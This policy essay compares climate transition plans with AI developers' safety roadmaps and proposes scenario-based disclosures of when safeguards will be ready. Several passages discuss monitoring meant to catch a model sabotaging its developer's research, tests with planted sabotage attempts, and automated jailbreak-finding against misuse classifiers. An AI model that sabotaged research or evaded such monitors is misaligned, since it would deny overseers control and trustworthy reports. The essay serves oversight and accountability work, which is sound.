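A transition plan sets out how a company will move to a low-carbon economy. It gives outsiders commitments to hold the company to, which a description of board oversight rarely does. Anthropic has published a similar plan for AI safety, with dated goals and a log of every change. OpenAI has set clearer dates for building more capable AI than for making it safe.

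### What goes into a transition plan

The TCFD's *Guidance on Metrics, Targets, and Transition Plans* (2021) says a transition plan should be part of the company's business strategy, rest on quantified targets and list specific actions. Each target needs a baseline, a date and, if that date is far off, interim targets. The company should report progress every year and review the plan at least every five years. According to Latham & Watkins' *TCFD Releases New Guidance on Climate-Related Metrics, Targets, and Transition Plans*, the guidance was also meant to link plans to estimates of financial impact.

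Britain's Transition Plan Taskforce, set up by the Treasury in 2022, published a more detailed framework in October 2023. It has 19 items under five headings: foundations, implementation strategy, engagement strategy, metrics and targets, and governance. A company using the framework describes the outside conditions its plan depends on and how it will work with suppliers, its industry and governments to bring them about. The IFRS Foundation took over the taskforce's materials in 2024 and used them in guidance issued in June 2025. IFRS S2 doesn't require a company to have a plan, but a company that has one must disclose the plan's main assumptions and dependencies, how it is paying for the plan, and its progress on plans it disclosed earlier.

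The cement maker's plan might look like this.

| Element | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Ambition | Cut emissions from 2 million tonnes in 2025 to 1 million by 2035 |
| Actions | Refit one kiln by 2030 and the other by 2035 |
| Interim target | 1.5 million tonnes by 2030 |
| Money | $30m a year |
| Dependencies | An import tax that lets the company pass on half of its carbon costs |
| Accountability | The chief operating officer is responsible, and the board publishes progress each year |

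Disclosing that the refit depends on the tax lets investors know in advance why it might be late, though this is easy to leave out. The company could also use the dependency as an excuse for delay, so a careful plan would include what the company will do if the tax is never introduced.

Governments have hesitated to make climate transition plans compulsory. In June 2025, the British government consulted on whether to require large companies to publish a plan or explain why they have none, and whether to require them to carry it out. The EU's 2024 law on corporate due diligence would have required large companies to adopt and carry out a plan, but negotiators agreed in December 2025 to delete that requirement. Companies covered by the EU's separate reporting law must still disclose any plan they have.

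### Whether companies keep to their plans

Many companies that report having a climate transition plan disclose too little for anyone to judge it. More than 18,600 companies answered CDP's climate questionnaire in 2022, and about 4,100 said they had a plan in line with 1.5°C. Only 81 gave enough detail to satisfy all 21 of CDP's indicators. Those indicators measure disclosure, so even those 81 companies might have had weak plans.

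Assessments of content cover far fewer companies. The *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2022*, by the NewClimate Institute and Carbon Market Watch, examined 25 large companies with net-zero or similar pledges. It estimated that the pledges would cut the companies' emissions by only about 40% on average, because many left out part of the value chain or relied on offsets. The two groups campaign for stricter climate policy and chose well-known companies, so the figure is a poor guide to companies in general.

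*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) provides the best evidence on what happens to targets. It covers 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. About 9% failed, 31% stopped reporting on their targets, so the outcomes never became public, and the other 60% reported success. The success rate was 87% among companies that reported an outcome, but it would be 60% overall if all the missing targets were failures. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between.

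These companies also faced very few consequences for failing. The researchers found no significant reaction in share prices, press coverage or environmental ratings, and the media covered only three of the failures. But press coverage and ratings had improved after the targets were announced. A company could therefore gain from setting an ambitious target even if it expected to miss it.

Some companies change their targets openly. BP said in 2020 that it would cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030, lowered the planned cut to 25% in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025. Investors could see these changes and argue about them.

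### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. GovAI explains that Anthropic introduced the risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap partly to compensate. The roadmap lists dated goals for security, safeguards against misuse, policy and, until October, alignment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the goals are public and the company will grade itself on them, but they are "not hard commitments". The company hopes that publishing them will push departments to do work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. The table uses the original wording and dates from Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of goals the company has finished, changed or retired.

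| Goal set in February 2026 | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse how keeping customers' data could help detect misuse | 1 April 2026 | Report finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic counted its June policy framework |
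| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, which sets out how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, with some parts done |
| Beat outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

This is a better record than most companies keep on climate. None of these goals can disappear, as 31% of the emissions targets did, because the archive keeps the old versions. The archive also shows how confident Anthropic was of meeting each goal, and the change log records corrections as minor as a mistyped date.

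Three of the five goals asked only for a document or the start of a project, which makes the record of success less impressive. Anthropic had said it was highly confident of meeting two of these three. One of the security projects was also delayed. It was due to produce an inventory of what extreme security would require by 15 May, but ten days before the deadline Anthropic moved it to 30 September so that staff could work on more basic security. Anthropic later judged the project's substance "broadly achieved", but noted that it had not focused on the physical controls that were part of the idea.

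The retired alignment goal is harder to grade. Anthropic reports that it kept the public Constitution up to date and published its assessments of how models behave. It tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended, and it stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Each explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic called the goal "retired" 18 days after it was due, and that label doesn't show whether the goal was met.

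Small changes of wording can also matter. Under the original goal, Anthropic had 90 days to update the public Constitution after a relevant internal update. In July, it changed the starting point to the deployment of a model trained on the new version, and called this a clarification. Suppose Anthropic changed the text on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 June. The old wording would have required publication by 1 April, and the new wording by 30 August. One argument for the new rule is that a text affects nobody until a model trained on it is deployed, but readers in this example would wait five months longer to see the change.

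The May version of the roadmap, which Anthropic also published, had a dated alignment goal. The October version has five dated goals and none of them is on alignment:

- a policy proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies (15 December 2026);
- automated investigations of attacks that use its models (1 January 2027);
- central records of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for threats (1 January 2027);
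- a policy proposal on the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why there isn't one (15 January 2027);
- a broad improvement in security (1 July 2027).

Anthropic considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, including consistent alignment audits, but the security goal isn't due until July. The October page still contains a February assessment that rates the risk of catastrophic sabotage "very low", although the August risk report had raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models to "low".

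The public roadmap gives no budget or staffing for any goal. The Responsible Scaling Officer must monitor whether the work gets enough resources, but this tells readers little about the amount. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or investment. This seems modest, because a company has much more control over its spending than over the results of research.

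If Anthropic misses a goal, the policy requires it to discuss this in a risk report. The policy states no other penalty. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not the quality of the results. Anthropic also says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because the company can't meet it. Outsiders will have trouble telling when that has happened, since a company can nearly always give another reason.

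### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have planned

OpenAI's best-known deadlines are for capabilities. The Decoder reported on a presentation in which OpenAI outlined plans for an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The presentation also divided safety into five layers, from a model's values to the security of the whole system, but the report gives no dates for these. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was making "strong progress" towards the 2028 goal (Fortune, 2026).

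OpenAI's safety plans mostly describe practices. *Managing frontier AI risk* covers isolating models during research, monitoring them when staff use them, and blocking misuse after release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that a framework is in progress. An aspiration like this can help a company choose a direction, but it isn't a target the company could fail to meet.

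The plan also depends heavily on the automated researcher and on competitors and governments. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* includes working on alignment with the automated researcher, so part of the safety work depends on the capability that makes it urgent. If the researcher turned out to be capable but untrustworthy, OpenAI would need another way to do that work. OpenAI also wants an international body that could coordinate a slowdown when safety falls behind. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

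Google DeepMind ties its safeguards to capabilities instead of dates. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes a process that begins with early-warning tests. When a model approaches a critical capability level, the company plans safeguards, assesses the risk that would remain and decides whether to accept it. A safety case is required once the model reaches that level.

Tying safeguards to model capabilities instead of dates has an advantage, because a safeguard can be finished on schedule and still be too late for the model it was meant for. But it gives outsiders no date after which they can call the work overdue. It also requires early warning: if a safeguard takes a year to build, the test that triggers the work has to give a year's notice.

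The table compares the three. The Google DeepMind column is based on Samadi's account of the company's framework, so it may leave out some of the company's plans.

| Element | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated goals | Five, on security, safeguards and policy | Mainly capabilities, plus regular reviews of its framework | None described |
| Interim milestones | Some, for security projects | The research intern | Early-warning tests |
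| Resources | No public budget | No safety budget identified | None described |
| Dependencies | Other developers and governments | The same, plus its own AI researcher | None described |
| Progress reports | Log of changes, archive and risk reports | Posts, system cards and outside assessments | Model cards and framework reports |
| If it falls short | Has to discuss the missed goal in a risk report | No consequence identified for a late safety goal | Decides whether to accept the remaining risk |

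Outside assessors could partly make up for the lack of dates. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The assessors can report how well a safeguard works, but not that it is late unless OpenAI has said when it should be ready.

### Rewriting one goal as a transition-plan entry

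Anthropic's goal for finding ways around its safeguards is a good one to rewrite because it already had a date and a test. The company uses classifiers, separate models that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and pays outsiders to find "jailbreaks", prompts that get past them. The goal was to have an internal method that would match or exceed everything those outsiders could find together.

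| Element | What Anthropic published | Fuller entry, with invented details |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The participants' "current collective abilities" | All the different jailbreaks that participants find on 8 questions and 3 versions of the classifier |
| Measure | A report judging whose findings are "more substantial in aggregate" | The share of those jailbreaks that the internal method also finds, plus any new ones |
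| Target | Match or exceed the participants | Find at least 90% of theirs, and more in total |
| Date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Interim milestone | None | Find 50% by 1 July 2026 |
| Owner | None named | The head of safeguards |
| Resources | None given | Six engineers and $5m of computing |
| Dependency | Research progress that "may be hard to predict" | The same, plus enough skilled people entering the bounty |
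| If missed | Discussion in a risk report | An explanation within 30 days, and a larger bounty until the method works |

Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from April to September. Across 24 combinations of 8 questions and 3 classifier versions, the system beat the best human submission on 23 and tied on one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

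That is a strong result, but a system can beat the best single submission without beating all the submissions combined. Suppose ten people each find a different weakness, and the system finds one slightly more serious than any of theirs. The system would win the comparison, but a company that relied on it alone would leave ten weaknesses unfixed. Anthropic judged that the system's findings were also more substantial in aggregate, and it plans to publish more detail. The fuller entry would have let readers check this from a single percentage.

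### Can a plan work without a unit or an endpoint?

Emissions have a common unit and an agreed endpoint, net zero. A cement maker that has reduced its emissions from 2 million tonnes to 1 million knows it has 1 million left to cut or remove. Alignment has no comparable measure of progress. When Anthropic's check of its training data found nothing new, the data might have been clean or the check might have been weak, and the company had no independent record, comparable to a cement maker's fuel bills, to show which. Anthropic said it retired the goal because it wanted more time to work out which alignment goals are most effective.

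OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a shared unit for limits on AI development, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. The unit is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word (strictly, each piece of a word) that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10, and one that gave it 1 in 5 would have a perplexity of 5. Lower scores mean better prediction, and models that predict better are usually more capable.

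Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, might help developers agree on when to stop and check a model, though scores are comparable only on the same text split into tokens the same way. It can't measure whether the safeguards are good enough to continue. OpenAI wants the first shared check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass the check.

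The lack of a common unit is a serious problem for comparing developers, but less so for checking whether one developer keeps its commitments. Climate targets had a unit, the tonne of CO2, and nearly a third of them still disappeared. A plan can also commit to actions and decision dates, which need no unit. Anthropic promised to finish its report on customer data by 1 April and, within six weeks after that, either to set a new goal or to announce that it wouldn't. It met both deadlines, and anyone could check that it met the second.

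A company can complete an action without making anyone safer. Anthropic's report on customer data went to its leadership, so outsiders don't know what it recommended or whether Anthropic was right to drop the subject as a goal. A decision date is more useful if the company also states beforehand what evidence would lead to each decision.

For example, a developer could promise that by 1 March its monitoring will catch at least 180 of 200 fake sabotage attempts planted in its internal systems. If it catches fewer, the board has two weeks to decide whether to restrict staff's use of the most capable model, and it publishes the decision. Planted attempts may be easier to catch than real ones, so catching 90% wouldn't prove that the monitoring is good enough, but catching only 60% would be a good reason to restrict the model.

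## Reporting on uncertain AI capabilities through scenarios

A plan for a safeguard needs more than a date, because nobody knows when the models that require the safeguard will arrive. A resilience disclosure, the item missing from Partnership on AI's draft, would address this uncertainty. A frontier developer would describe several capability trajectories (possible courses of AI ability over time), assess whether its safeguards and finances would hold up in each, and explain what it would do if they would not.

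### How far apart the forecasts are

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence, by which he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, within about three months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains that earlier in the year he would have put it most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027, largely because AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

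Other informed people disagree with him in both directions. The table draws from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published two weeks later, and *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It also includes OpenAI's target.

| Who | Forecast or target |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board | On the current trajectory, a one in three chance within a year of superintelligence able to overthrow the government |
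| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project | Over 50% chance before 2029 of an "intelligence explosion" that makes AI better than any human expert |
| OpenAI | Target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind | 10–20% chance of that explosion before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation |

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which better AI could make research so efficient that developers get ten years of progress in six months without more chips. Kokotajlo thinks this will probably happen soon, while Erdil thinks the evidence for it is too weak. Because they disagree about how AI progress works, this is a case of deep uncertainty, and averaging their dates would not help much.

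But a developer doesn't have to decide who is right. According to Patel, the two agree that the gap between their probabilities is not huge and that the world needs a plan either way. Even Erdil's 10–20% is far too high for a company to leave the fast scenario out of its analysis.

Forecasts of harm differ even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Experts in MIT's survey put the chance that various AI risks would cause severe or catastrophic harm by the same year at around 50% for each risk. The MIT survey included less extreme harms and assumed no extra precautions, which probably explains much of the gap. A developer could cite either survey and sound well informed, so it would have to define the harm it is forecasting.

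### What the EU requires and what Anthropic has published

The rule closest to a resilience disclosure is in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI law. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires a developer to divide each serious risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and to estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than any of its current models. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must justify it, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

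Developers also have to describe how they intend to develop each model over the next six months, how more advanced models might differ, and which new safeguards they plan for those models. At least once a year, they must check whether their framework still suits the way they expect to build and use models over the following 12 months.

The Code also requires "systemic risk scenarios". Unlike the TCFD's scenarios, these describe ways a model could cause harm, such as by helping someone attack a power grid. A developer could write dozens of them without considering what would happen if its models improved twice as fast as it expected.

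The main gap is that the Code doesn't expressly require a developer to say when its safeguards will be ready, although it must estimate when the next tier will arrive and describe the safeguards each tier needs. If the developer leaves that date out, readers can't tell whether a tier expected in two years will arrive before its safeguards, which could take one year or three.

The public may not see the estimate. The EU's AI Office gets the full framework, while everyone else gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. Companies can use METR's (2025) example framework for an imaginary developer as a template for the estimates.

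Anthropic has published one finding about its future models, in a document for investors, and it concerns the company's threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus first warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it believed this particular model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

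As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. Someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important one. But the announcement covers only one expected future. A resilience disclosure would also cover what Anthropic would do if progress were much faster or slower than expected.

### The search for a reference scenario

Several organisations have published AI scenarios that developers could use in common. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, describes four, from stalled to accelerated progress. According to the OECD, this work contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence by an international group of experts.

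The British government has set out five AI scenarios, ranging from slow progress to a take-off, according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the government's science office (GO-Science), presents them as a shared baseline for planning across departments, not as predictions. They replaced a 2023 set that AI progress had made out of date.

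*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) also describes five scenarios, written to support decisions under deep uncertainty. They range from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. The think tank behind the paper, the Centre for Future Generations, drew on Shell's energy scenarios and the pathways used in climate research, so scenario analysis reached AI by much the same route as it reached the TCFD.

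None of these sets is equivalent to the 2°C scenario. Governments had already agreed on 2°C as a limit, but no treaty limits AI capabilities. Temperature also has a standard unit, unlike AI capabilities, and climate modellers had published hundreds of paths that companies could use. The AI scenarios were written mainly for governments, which need to know what society might look like in 2030, while a developer needs to know whether its monitoring will be ready in 13 months or 23.

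Experts also haven't settled the underlying science, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the notable lack of stable consensus to the pace of technological change. But a reference scenario only has to be the same for every company and demanding enough to reveal weaknesses, so it doesn't need to be the most likely future.

American terrorism insurance offers a precedent. The US Treasury writes a detailed attack scenario each year, and insurers estimate what the attack would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The whole insurance programme costs the government $4–7m a year to run. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose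 a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risk.

This system prevents insurers from choosing an easy scenario, but it would need some changes for AI developers. Insurers estimate losses from one event, while developers would need a trajectory to test their safeguards against. The Treasury also receives insurers' answers only as anonymous totals, and such totals would prevent anyone from comparing developers. Anonymity would be hard to preserve in any case, since the EU chapter's drafters expected its rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

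Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the European Commission is considering combined industry-wide forecasts of computing capacity, algorithmic efficiency and data supply. These would make developers' estimates easier to compare. However, a combined forecast would probably fall near the middle of developers' expectations, whereas the 2°C scenario was useful because it was demanding. The Commission would therefore need to add a scenario with faster progress, which would also reduce the risk of every developer relying on the same mistaken forecast.

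### A worked example

Suppose a developer's best model can complete software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, or two working days. Once a model can complete tasks that take more than 160 hours, about a month of work, the company's safety framework requires monitoring that can catch a model sabotaging the company's research. The monitoring will be ready in 18 months.

The threshold is ten times the current task length, which is 3.3 doublings away (log₂ 10). The time left is therefore:

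months to threshold = 3.3 × months per doubling

| Task length doubles every | Possible reason | Threshold arrives in | Monitoring is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Chips and electricity run short | 40 months | 22 months early |
| 7 months | A past trend continues | 23 months | 5 months early |
| 4 months | AI speeds up AI research | 13 months | 5 months late |

The 7-month figure comes from *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a lecture at CBMM, an MIT research centre. The 4-month case is not extreme. According to Patel, METR concluded that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and halving a 7-month doubling time would give 3.5 months.

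The monitoring will be ready in time if task length takes longer than 5.4 months to double (18 ÷ 3.3). This threshold is more useful than any number in the table because readers who disagree about the future of AI can compare it with their own expectations. If the company left out the 4-month scenario, it could truthfully report that its monitoring would be ready in every scenario it had tested.

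The middle case is also riskier than it looks, because the completion dates for safeguards are uncertain too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal about three months early but postponed another piece of security work by four and a half months. In the middle case, a delay of that length would leave less than a month to spare.

The company also needs a warning indicator. Timing the latest doubling works better than watching for a model that completes 32-hour tasks sooner than expected, which would work badly if progress sped up gradually. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months, exactly matching the past trend, and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before. The threshold would arrive in 16 months, two months before the monitoring. The second doubling would take 4.9 months, below the 5.4-month limit, so the company would have about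 four months' warning.

The company's disclosure might read:

> Our best model completes software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. Once a model can complete 160-hour tasks, we will need monitoring that can catch it sabotaging our research. We expect to finish building that monitoring in 18 months. If task length doubles every 12 months, because chips and electricity run short, we will reach the 160-hour threshold in about 40 months. If it keeps doubling every 7 months, as it has in the past, we will reach the threshold in 23 months. The monitoring will be ready in both cases. If AI speeds up our research and task length doubles every 4 months, we will reach the threshold in 13 months, about five months before the monitoring is ready. We test all our models every month, including those that only our staff use. If a doubling takes less than 5.4 months, we will tell the public within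 two weeks and move 20 more engineers to the monitoring project. If a model reaches the threshold before the monitoring is ready, nobody inside or outside the company will use that model until the monitoring is ready, even if a competitor has released a similar one. In the fastest scenario, this would cost us about $3bn, which we can pay from cash we already hold.

This takes up less than a page, and outsiders could check most of it later. It covers the company's finances as well as its safeguards.

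### Checking the draft for the seven climate misuses

The draft would avoid some of the mistakes that Lafleur and Pelz found in climate reports, but not all of them.

| Misuse in climate reports | The same mistake here | Does the draft avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out carbon removal after 2050 | Leaving out that the safeguard depends on help from future AI | No: it doesn't explain how the company will build the monitoring |
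| Using old scenarios | Using an old doubling time | No: the 7-month trend has no date |
| Merging pathways into a range | Reporting only "13 to 40 months" | Yes |
| Combining incompatible scenarios | Assuming fast AI progress for safety research and slow progress for everything else | Yes: the monitoring takes 18 months in all three |
| Leaving out likelihood or long-term temperature | Leaving out likelihood, or what happens after the threshold | No |
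| Giving a target without the path to it | Giving a date for the safeguard without milestones | No |
| Comparing one industry with the whole economy | Applying an industry-wide trend to one company's models | No: it doesn't give the company's own trend |

The most serious omission is probably what happens after the threshold is crossed. If task length doubled every 4 months, it would reach about 360 hours by month 18. The company has promised not to use a model that crosses the threshold, but it hasn't promised to stop training new ones. By the time the monitoring was ready, the company might have models that could handle tasks more than twice as long as those the monitoring was designed for.

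Hidden dependence on future AI is a realistic worry because OpenAI already plans to use its automated researcher for alignment work. If the monitoring depended on similar help, slow AI progress could delay both the monitoring and the threshold, and the 12-month scenario would be less safe than it looks.

The company could fix most of these problems in a few sentences that date its trend, compare that trend with its own models, promise a working prototype by month 9, and state how long a task its monitoring can handle. Likelihood is harder to fix, but the company could publish the range of its forecasters' estimates, which would be more honest than a single figure that few of them believed.

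### Objections to publishing scenarios

A figure like "13 months" can look more precise than it is. If the tests underestimate the model and it can already complete 32-hour tasks, the threshold is only 2.3 doublings away. Models would then reach it in 16 months even on the past trend, so the monitoring would be late in the middle scenario too. The date also depends on the required success rate. The MIT lecture extrapolated that models would do a full day's work in early 2027 if they had to succeed half the time, but perhaps not until 2028 if they had to be more reliable.

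These are good reasons to round the figures, state the success rate and show how the answer changes if the starting point is wrong, but not to withhold the figures. The company has to assume something about timing when it decides how many engineers to assign to monitoring, and without numbers nobody can tell whether that assumption was reasonable.

Commercial secrecy is a more serious problem. Even if the company tried to hide its position, a competitor could calculate from the 18 months and the 5.4-month limit that the threshold was 3.3 doublings away. If the threshold was public, the competitor would then know what the company's best internal model could do. Publishing a gap in the safeguards might also help attackers decide when to attack.

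With reference scenarios, the company could give regulators the full calculation and tell the public only whether its safeguards would be ready in each scenario. The public could not check the calculation but could still compare developers.

A frontier developer helps decide how fast AI advances, an influence with no close parallel in climate reporting, where a cement maker, for example, can't set the carbon price. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people's choices change the size of the risk, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. The roadmap from Anthropic, his company, treats the speed of research as a separate policy question, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

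If Amodei is right, a developer shouldn't describe a 4-month doubling time as something outside its control. Its scenarios should cover external conditions, such as chip supply and what competitors do, and it should report its own decision to speed up or slow down as an action. OpenAI's date of March 2028 shows how easily external conditions and a developer's own choices get mixed up, since the company is working to meet that date.

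Competition would put the most pressure on these promises in the fast scenario, when several companies might cross the threshold at about the same time. Some developers' frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses for cases where a developer wants to advance because a competitor has deployed something potentially unsafe. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the EU's AI Office told companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A developer that keeps such a clause should therefore disclose whether the clause would apply in the fast scenario. Otherwise, readers could easily overestimate how firm the promise to hold a model back is.

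The last objection is that AI changes too fast for annual reports. In the 4-month scenario, task length would grow eightfold in a year. If the company published its draft today and reported again in 12 months, the second report would come out less than six weeks before its models reached the threshold. The EU's six-month updates and Anthropic's risk reports suit this pace better.

Forecasts can be updated even more often. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses AI models to make weekly forecasts of catastrophes, including how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. A board can't sensibly rewrite its plans every week, but it could review the scenarios twice a year, publish the warning indicator every month, and issue an extra report whenever the indicator crossed its limit. Anthropic's prospectus shows that a company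 can report this quickly. The company announced that it had met its research threshold at most about two weeks after warning that it might soon do so.
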